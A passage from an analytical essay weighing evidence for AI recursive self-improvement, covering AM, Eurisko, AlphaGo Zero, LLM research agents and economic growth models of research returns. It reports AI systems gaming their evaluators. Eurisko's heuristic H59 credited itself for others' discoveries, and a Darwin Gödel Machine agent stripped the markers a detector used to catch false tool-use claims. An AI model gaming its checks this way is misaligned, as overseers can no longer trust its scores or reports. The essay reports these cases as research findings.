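Many forecasts were too vague to score properly. Minsky's "within a generation" could mean 20 years or 35, and neither he nor Simon gave a probability for his date. A forecaster who thought a false claim was 60% likely made a much smaller error than one who was certain of it, but both may have written the same sentence.

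Funding cuts make the winters harder to interpret, because they slowed the research whose progress people were judging. Minsky and Papert's readers expected little from neural networks and funded little work on them, and progress was slow for fifteen years. More funding would probably have shortened that delay, though perhaps not by much. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that simulated networks had at most a few thousand neurons, compared with billions in the brain. More grants could not have closed that gap quickly. The American cuts also had causes unrelated to the quality of AI. In 1973 Congress, worried about the military's influence on universities during the Vietnam War, barred the military's research agency from funding work without a direct military purpose.

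If investors abandon a good approach because a related one failed, the good approach takes longer to develop, even though their disappointment in it was unjustified. A shortfall can therefore make an early date for recursive self-improvement less likely in two ways, by closing one route and by reducing the money for the others.

### Early dates and late dates

When a leading technique fails, forecasters should lose much more confidence in an early date than in a late one, as in the earlier example with 2030 and 2050. In the AI winters, the failure of symbolic AI was good evidence against human-level AI by the 1980s, which did not appear, but poor evidence that machines would never have general abilities. People who concluded that they never would missed the approach that later succeeded. Even someone like Good, who had not committed himself to symbolic AI, had reason to doubt the early dates,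 because almost nobody in the 1970s was working on another technique that could be ready in time.

Some people reached roughly this view before the first AI winter. In 1961 Shannon said that efficient machines for recognising patterns and translating languages "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". He guessed that its individual components would not carry out simple, easily described functions, which describes a neural network well. Two years later he wrote that research on simulated neurons had a long-range future but would probably produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two. He expected remarkable advances from symbolic programs in the same period, which was too optimistic. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists of the time after 15 hours with them, but would probably have agreed with Shannon after 40 hours of serious study. He admits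 that he cannot be sure, since he already knew how the next fifty years had turned out.

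## Experiments with programs that improve themselves, from Eurisko to today's laboratories

Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that improve themselves on a small scale, first with symbolic rules, then with game-playing neural networks and now with LLMs. These programs provide some evidence about the loop claim, which the AI winters did not test. Comparing the three paradigms is a good way to look for paradigm-general evidence, because an obstacle found in all of them will probably affect the next paradigm too, while an obstacle found in only one may disappear with that paradigm.

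### Improving the improver

A program can improve an answer, itself, or its way of improving. *What Improves, Who Drives It* uses the word "improver" for the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep:

next version = improver(current version, feedback)

An LLM that criticises and rewrites its own essay improves the essay, but it will start the next one no better than before. If developers train the LLM on its best essays, the LLM improves, but the training method stays the same. The intelligence explosion I. J. Good imagined requires the method of improvement to get better too, because otherwise a fixed method is working on a system that becomes harder and harder to improve.

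Self-improvement loops also differ in how closed they are, meaning how much of the work they do without people. In the most open kind, people choose the goal, write the test and approve each change, while in a fully closed loop AI does all of this. Most self-improvement today is bounded. People set a goal and a test, the system gets closer to passing, and progress stops when there is little left to gain. In a closed research loop, AI would also have to choose which questions deserve study, and there is no simple test for that.

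### AM and the discovery of prime numbers

Doug Lenat, who later began Cyc, wrote a program called AM for his Stanford doctoral thesis, finished in 1976. AM explored elementary mathematics by defining concepts, looking for examples of them and proposing conjectures, but it could not prove theorems. It started with 115 basic concepts, mostly about sets, and roughly 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next (Lenat, 1979, *AM article for AI Handbook*).

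AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as "find examples of prime numbers", and scored each task by the reasons for doing it. It took the task with the highest score and ran the relevant heuristics. These could fill in facts about a concept, define a new concept or add tasks to the list. AM then took the next task. It reached prime numbers roughly like this:

1. AM compared random pairs of objects to find equal sets, and found very few. One heuristic recommended generalising any concept with few examples.
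2. One of the generalisations was "has the same length as", which led to numbers and then to arithmetic.
3. Another heuristic recommended studying the inverse of any interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication led to the divisors of a number.
4. A third recommended looking at extreme cases, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. Only the number 1 had a single divisor, but many numbers had exactly two. Lenat renamed these "primes".
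5. AM found that every number it knew with three divisors, such as 49, was the square of a prime.

In a couple of hours, AM defined about 300 concepts, half of them well known to mathematicians. It conjectured that every number has only one prime factorisation, which is true, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It also found a new result about numbers with unusually many divisors.

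AM then stopped finding good concepts. As its concepts moved further from the sets it had started with, its heuristics became less useful. It never mastered remainders or exponents, which stopped its progress in number theory. AM could add new mathematical concepts but not new heuristics, so its method of finding concepts stayed fixed.

### Eurisko and the heuristic that took the credit

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, removed this restriction. It stored each heuristic as a concept, so that heuristics could examine and change one another.

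In an example from Lenat's *EURISKO*, one heuristic had succeeded many times, so another heuristic led the program to generalise it. Eurisko did this by replacing an "and" in the first heuristic's conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was useful no more often than the original, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake, and kept records of how well they worked. One surviving rule, never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, slightly improved Eurisko's ability to improve its own heuristics.

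Eurisko became famous for winning a tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981. Players had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, and the rules ran to more than 100 pages. Lenat gave Eurisko a conventional design of twenty large ships. Eurisko varied the design, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical battle, four exchanges of fire reduced an enemy fleet of twenty ships to one, while Eurisko still had 46. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a very different fleet.

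Eurisko's discoveries were mostly loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Eurisko was also far from improving itself unaided. During 1,300 hours of computing, Lenat stepped in about every twelve hours to delete bad heuristics and reward good ones, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the win.

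In mathematics, Eurisko considered about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Eurisko did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips, a field that people had hardly explored. Lenat had also hoped that it would usefully rewrite the code that controlled it, but its rewrites always produced bugs.

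Eurisko gave each heuristic a rating based on how useful it had been. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached 999 out of 1,000. Lenat could not see why the rating was so high until he watched H59 run and found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards were hard to build because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including the safeguards. Lenat finally put a small part of the program where the heuristics could not modify it.

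H59's cheating arose without anyone designing it, because Eurisko favoured heuristics with high ratings and taking credit for discoveries was easier than making them. Lenat's solution has a drawback that applies to any self-improving system. Protecting the test that people use to tell whether the system is improving stops the system from improving that part of itself, but a system that can change everything can also change the test.

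### Four explanations for the stall

Lenat first blamed AM's limitations on its fixed heuristics. But by 1984, he and Brown argued in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that the crucial factor was how a program represents its concepts.

AM represented each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language closely related to mathematics, so a small change to a program often produced another meaningful concept. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, fewer changes produced anything useful. Heuristics could run to more than a page of code, and almost any change made them useless. Lenat divided each heuristic into many short parts, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. But Eurisko then needed a new kind of part for about every seven heuristics it found.

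Ken Haase of MIT rebuilt parts of both programs and found another cause. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argued that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can use its new concepts in the same way as its old ones. The method that led AM to numbers worked only once, because it could recognise only a few patterns in lists, and the numbers it produced had none of those patterns.

Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, suspected that AM started near so many interesting concepts that almost any search would have found them. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had written a program that rediscovered addition, square roots, logarithms and much else by brute force. By then Lenat had another explanation, that programs need an enormous store of common sense, which he was trying to give Cyc. Dietterich complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of these explanations. Ritchie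 and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, had already criticised AM's techniques as obscure, despite its impressive performance.

The right explanation matters because only some of these problems are specific to symbolic AI. LLMs can make sensible changes to programs much longer than a page, so they have largely escaped the problem that Lenat and Brown described. If Dietterich was right that AM found the easy discoveries first, any self-improving system might face the same problem. The evidence does not settle which of them was right. In the 1980s, Eurisko's difficulties were a good reason to doubt that symbolic AI would automate research, but they were weak evidence against the loop claim because Lenat was still doing more than half of the work.

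### AlphaGo Zero's self-play

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It consisted of a neural network and a search procedure. For any position, the network estimated how good each move was and who would win. The search used these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually found better moves than the network had suggested. Training repeated four steps:

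1. The program played games against itself, using the search to choose each move.
2. The rules of Go determined the winner.
3. Training adjusted the network to make its move probabilities more like those of the search, and its predictions more like the actual results.
4. The better network made the next search stronger.

The third step minimised a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

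Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. The search assigns each move a probability π, the network assigns it a probability p, and the sum covers all moves. The last term keeps the network's connection strengths, θ, from becoming too large.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat the strongest earlier version 89 games to 11. The team also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. This network predicted experts' moves better but lost to the self-taught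 program.

AlphaGo Zero improved part of its own training process, because a stronger network made the search choose better moves for the network to learn from. But people had designed the network, the search and the training rule, and self-play could not change those designs, which mattered a great deal. When Silver and colleagues kept the training data fixed, a newer type of network raised playing strength by more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Combining two networks into one added about 600 more.

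The feedback was also unusually good, because the rules determined the winner of every game with almost no computation, and the program could raise its score only by winning. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials. AI research includes some structured problems, but also many questions where nobody can say which answer is best.

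### Yudkowsky and Hanson on what AlphaGo Zero showed

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI system could rapidly overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, but Hanson thought powerful AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts from many companies, so no project would get far ahead.

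In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. A single laboratory built it, with a simpler design than earlier versions. Computer Go had gone from far below professional players to far above them in about two years, even without the recursive self-improvement on which he had based most of his argument. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He also admitted that he had not expected such fast progress and had lost money betting against it.

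Hanson replied that they had disagreed about abilities as broad as the whole economy. He said computer scientists had long used simple, general tools, such as methods for sorting lists, that beat people at particular tasks, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. In his experience, broad software systems needed complicated combinations of many tools. He thought the best evidence would be how complex such systems turned out to be.

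AlphaGo Zero's success was more probable if Yudkowsky was right about simple designs, but also fairly probable if Hanson was right, since he expected more tools of this kind. The Bayes factor should therefore have favoured Yudkowsky slightly. The result should have shifted beliefs about how sudden takeoff would be, but hardly affected belief in the loop claim, because AlphaGo Zero did no AI research.

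LLMs have since provided some of the evidence that Hanson asked for, and it partly supports both him and Yudkowsky. A fairly simple design can handle an enormous range of tasks, as Yudkowsky would have expected. In Hanson's favor, LLMs learned from a vast amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without, and several companies have built systems of similar strength.

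### Faster programmers and the share of code

Researchers studying LLMs can start with the simpler question of whether the models make their users faster. In 2025, METR tested this with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

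METR's follow-up began later that year with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but both results were consistent with no effect. Many participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. If these were the tasks where AI helped most, the trial underestimated the benefit. Both trials are too old to show how much the models of late 2026 help, but the first is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

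Figures on AI-written code, such as the share of over 80% that Anthropic reported for May 2026, do not measure the pace of research. If programmers write 100 lines a week and AI adds another 400, the AI share is 80%, even if the extra lines are useless and the research is no faster.

Useful code directly speeds up only the part of research that consists of coding. If coding takes a fraction c of a project's time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

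1 / (1 − c + c/s)

If coding takes 40% of a project's time, making it ten times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of about 1.6. Making it instantaneous raises this only to 1.7, because people must still choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. This calculation may underestimate the benefit, since faster coding lets researchers try experiments that were not worth the effort before. But the AI share of code could rise from 80% to 100% without much effect on the pace of progress.

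### Research that a program can score

LLM agents do best at research when a program can score their work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving the training of a small language model, at using weaker models to train stronger ones, and at improving the software that runs automated experiments.

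The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, is a modern relative of Eurisko. It is a coding agent that edits its own code. Each new version takes a set of programming tests, and working versions join an archive from which later versions can start, so a mediocre version can still have a very good descendant. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20% to 50%. As the agents became better programmers, they should also have become better at modifying themselves. This was only a partial improvement to the improver, because the underlying LLM and the method of choosing versions from the archive stayed fixed.

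Zhang and colleagues also found an agent that exploited its scoring system, as H59 had in Eurisko. In a separate experiment, they tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used software tools, and scored them with a program that detected such claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

Anthropic has tried the same approach on AI safety research. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents had reduced ten measurable failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence for the route claim, because the agents did real research and were compared with people. But the failures were already well understood, and people had decided which ones mattered and how to measure them.

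### Research without a score

Another study from August 2026, *TASTE* by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested models on the judgement that such experiments leave to people. It gave them 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score at least as well as that model about one time in 25, so the model may have had little judgement. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

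Researchers have often tested agents on entire projects by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. A system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this is a weak test. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reviewed the same papers, the results suggested that about half the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Papers are also easy to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes.

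Kirgis and colleagues instead took the main research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one on LLM personas and one on detecting when tables of data have changed too much for a model to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with $3,000 for LLM use and separate computing power for experiments. The submissions' authors then graded the results.

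The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering was much better than the research. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing computers and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nine of the 11 colleagues who had predicted how this part would go expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents failed mainly through poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when those failed, concluded that no method of that general kind would work. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small experiments that could not have shown much, and they finished with more than half their LLM budget unspent.

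The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and weakening their claims when they should have redesigned the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can judge research better than it can do research, developers could use the judge to train better researchers. This would be a powerful way to close the self-improvement loop. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The TASTE results are not encouraging either.

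Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one question, but companies have released stronger models since. Kirgis and colleagues also do not know how much of AI development needs open-ended research. If most of it consists of raising scores on measures that people have already chosen, agents with poor judgement could still automate most of it, and these failures would be only weak evidence against the route claim.

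### Obstacles common to all three paradigms

None of these systems could change the whole of its improver, and all of them relied on feedback that people had set up.

| System | Source of feedback | What the system could not change |
|---|---|---|
| AM | Heuristics for judging what was interesting | Its heuristics |
| Eurisko | Experiments, simulated battles and Lenat | A small protected part of its code |
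| AlphaGo Zero | The rules of Go | The network's design, the search and the training rule |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Programming tests | The LLM and the method of choosing versions |
| Agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study | AI reviewers | The LLM |

The need for checkable feedback is the best candidate for a general obstacle. *What Improves, Who Drives It* reports that LLMs can make their answers worse when they correct themselves, but that the answers can improve when errors are reliably identified. Progress has been most impressive where checking is easiest, as in Go and in mathematics, where computers can verify a proof. This need is likely to exist in any paradigm, because a system without a reliable check cannot distinguish an improvement from a mere change. This counts somewhat against the loop claim. A loop could still run quickly on the parts of AI research that have good measurements,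 such as making training cheaper, while the rest would depend on slower or less reliable judgements.

Programs have also gamed their evaluators in more than one paradigm, though not everywhere. This happened in Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine when a program could alter the evidence used to score it. AlphaGo Zero was scored by the rules of Go, which it could not alter. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by their agents, which abandoned impressive claims when experiments contradicted them. Gaming can make self-improvement appear to accelerate when the system has only become better at earning high scores, so forecasters should give less weight to gains on tests that the system can influence.

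A mostly fixed improver should run into diminishing returns whether or not the loop claim is true, so the flattening of gains in these experiments is only weak evidence against the claim. AM and Eurisko ran short of useful discoveries, AlphaGo Zero improved fastest at the beginning, and repeated revision did not fix the agents' papers. Suppose each of these three results has a probability of 0.95 if the loop claim is true and 1 if it is false. If the results are independent, together they lower the claim's probability only from 0.5 to 0.46. They probably aren't independent, since a fixed improver may explain all three.

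### What has changed since Eurisko

LLMs are much broader than the earlier systems. Lenat had to add 146 concepts by hand before Eurisko could play Traveller, and AlphaGo Zero learned only Go. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents no special guidance for either research question, yet the agents could do the engineering for both. This breadth makes the route claim considerably more probable for LLMs than it was for symbolic AI or game-playing systems.

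LLMs also do a real share of the work that produces their successors. Eurisko's fleets did not help Lenat build a better Eurisko, and AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go did not help DeepMind design a better network. But when an LLM writes code for training the next LLM, improving the first can directly help improve the second. This also makes early dates more probable, although better agents are not necessarily better at producing their successors.

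A direct test would give two generations of AI researchers the same starting model, computing power and time, and compare how much each improved the model. A better result from the newer generation would show that it is better at improving models, but would not establish the loop claim, because in practice the newer generation starts from a better model, which may be harder to improve. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether the researchers' ability grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Economists describe this balance with a parameter called r.

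## Growth models and the measured returns to AI research

The parameter r comes from an economic model that is older than any AI system able to do research. The model could describe any paradigm, but most of the AI data researchers have put into it come from deep learning.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how technology advances in a whole economy, and Ord shows how later researchers adapted it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

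rate of improvement of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes research only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fixed team's annual percentage gain falls by about 30% every time A doubles.

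Once AI does all the research, L depends on A. The number of AI researchers a company can run is proportional to its computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Replacing L with C × A gives

rate of improvement of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). The ratio λ/β is r, the number of doublings of efficiency gained from each doubling of cumulative research effort. When r is above 1, λ is greater than β, so the growth rate rises as A rises and progress accelerates. When r is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the one before.

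Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The two notations are easy to confuse because progress starts to accelerate at r = 1 in both, but with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 in the notation used here and 1.1 in Ord's.

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before it. The table compares two cases, using the length of the first doubling as the unit of time.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 (r = 0.8) |
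|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Time for 10 doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold gain) | 11.2 | 41.8 |
| Time until A becomes infinite | 14.9 | Never |

Nobody expects A to become infinite, because something would stop the process first. The earlier rows matter more, because someone measuring progress during the first few doublings could hardly tell the two cases apart. Progress can also be very fast when r is below 1. If r were 0.8 and the first doubling took a month, efficiency would still grow a thousandfold in 14 months.

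In the model, the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence stays the same. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on improving its intelligence. But Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably not change the world much. The model therefore assumes that the first AI researchers are already good enough to do the whole job.

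### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Ho and Whitfill applied the model to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was large enough that values below 1 were also plausible.

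Papers are a poor measure of effort, partly because ideas move between fields. Transformers use a technique called residual connections, for example, which owes a lot to computer vision, but a count of papers on language leaves that work out. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's records for 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. In continuous growth rates, the combined input grew at

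2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85 = 1.15

They took efficiency to have tripled each year, which is a continuous rate of 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold. This method has the opposite fault to the paper count, because it attributes all the progress to company research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

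The r of 0.96 applies when all research inputs grow together. But in an explosion driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers would grow rapidly while the computers available for their experiments stayed about the same.

Ho and Whitfill correct for this with the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard way to combine two inputs in economics. In this formula, a shortage of computing slows research but never stops it. If computing has two thirds of the weight and researchers have one third, doubling the number of researchers raises research input by only about 26%. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide every estimate of r by three, which puts all of them below 1. The estimate from OpenAI falls to 0.32.

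Whether this correction is right depends on how well additional researchers can make up for scarce computing, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when growth would be explosive for each range of σ:

- If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace computing, and the condition is still that λ exceeds β.
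- If σ is exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas formula applies. The condition is that λ, multiplied by labour's share of the weight, exceeds β.
- If σ is below 1, computing limits research no matter how many researchers there are. Growth is explosive only if β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

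Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily companies can substitute between computing and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, a company that could easily replace one with the other should have bought much more computing per employee. The companies did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest AI models, so the cost of an experiment rises as those models grow. The estimate was then −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, additional researchers would be useless without additional experiments.

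These results give little reason to shift beliefs in either direction. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. The second version is meant to measure the effect of the number of near-frontier experiments, but this assumption fixes that number in advance. The first version has better data, but if that version were correct, accounting for model size should not have changed the result.

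A bottleneck may also limit research only after progress has sped up a lot. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case in which σ is about 0.83, although no good estimate of σ exists for AI research. At that value, computing must eventually limit research, but an unlimited supply of AI researchers would still make software progress about 30 times as fast as today. Whitfill and Wu's condition would rule out explosive growth here, but decades of progress at today's pace could arrive in a few years, which many people would call an intelligence explosion.

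### How fast efficiency has grown

The estimates of r also depend on how fast software has improved, which researchers usually measure by how much less computing it takes to train a model to a given level. The tripling that Ho and Whitfill used comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability. Their main estimate was a sixfold gain each year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold across different families of models, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. That essay's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

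The data are very noisy. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, a model of similar ability, and used about a fifth as much computing. Taken literally, this implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 5 every month, or about 240 million every year.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's paper on the software intelligence explosion, pointed out that estimates of r had used a slow rate of threefold a year. The next table repeats the calculation for OpenAI with faster rates.

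| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research inputs grow together | r if computing stays fixed (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Raising the yearly improvement in efficiency from threefold to tenfold only about doubles r, because r depends on the number of doublings. Epoch AI expects the same change to raise r several times over. With computing fixed, efficiency would have to improve about 32-fold a year for r to reach 1, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range. Uncertainty about bottlenecks therefore matters more than uncertainty about the pace of progress, at least for plausible rates.

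### How much came from a few changes

Both columns assume that research produced the gains in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without well-known improvements. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than half. Multiplying their separate effects, including that of the switch to transformers, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the effects overlapped, and together the improvements produced only a 7.9-fold gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

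Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by improvements that become more valuable as models grow. Before transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time. At the scale of training common in 2017, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much computing as a modern transformer to perform equally well. At the scale of 2023, it needed about 352 times as much as even an early kind of transformer. A better rule for dividing computing between model size and the amount of training text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they included contributed a factor of 2.6. Together, these multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers makes up 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which counts each doubling equally.

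Part of the past growth in efficiency came from using an existing invention at a larger scale, and that part would stop if computing power stopped growing. Estimates that credit all of the growth to research therefore overestimate r, the returns to research, and overstate the evidence for an intelligence explosion.

The 72% figure is uncertain, however. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from LSTMs trained with less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing typical of 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credited transformers with only about 20% of the gains over nine years, though it noted that this could be too low if transformers also made it easier to use more computing. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year before its 2026 essay even though the computing used to train them grew little, so larger scale cannot explain that improvement.

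Better data is another possible explanation. Developers now filter and rewrite their training text, and they often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training computing. Distillation reproduces existing abilities with less computing, but it requires a larger model to learn from, so it cannot by itself extend what the best models can do.

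Ho and Whitfill think that a large role for data could make an explosion less likely. Epoch AI suggests the opposite possibility, that AI might improve itself rapidly just by building better tasks to practise on. Which is more likely probably depends on whether AI can make the data itself or has to get it from people. Overall, Epoch AI thinks compute bottlenecks will probably prevent the most extreme acceleration, but it still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve software 100,000-fold in a year.

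### Generation time

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. But developers have to finish building an AI system before it can do research, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Ord calls the time it takes to complete one cycle of the loop the generation time, and shows that it determines which kinds of growth are possible.

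If the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gains are. A can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit.

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 argument for an "infinity point" depends on doubling times shrinking without limit. Suppose that AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. Working twice as fast, they make the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, then after five doublings, nearly four years in, each further doubling takes a month. Speed then grows at a steady rate of about 4,000-fold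 a year and never becomes infinite.

Growth can also keep accelerating without reaching infinity. If A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would outgrow every exponential but still be finite on every date. In the usual growth equation, acceleration always leads to infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation, and that growth normally accelerates without reaching infinity once each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

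Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. At first, AI shortens the generation time, so progress accelerates. Once the generation time can't get any shorter, progress continues at a fast, steady percentage rate, and eventually levels off as improvements run out. The loop claim requires only that the acceleration in the first phase be strong and last long enough. Ord's result is therefore a good reason to doubt predictions of near-infinite growth but only a weak reason to doubt the loop claim.

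Returns that are low over one range of A may be high over the next, so a few years of data cannot show whether growth would be explosive in the long run. Ord would count a measured acceleration as limited evidence for an explosion, and a slowdown as limited evidence against one.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion is weak even before anyone measures r. He thinks the claim that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude is so extraordinary that it should have a low probability until someone provides very strong evidence. He also points out that rapid growth often slows. For example, a 1960 model of world population predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

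His most important empirical argument is that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold. He thinks using AIs as researchers would not solve this, because the difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents".

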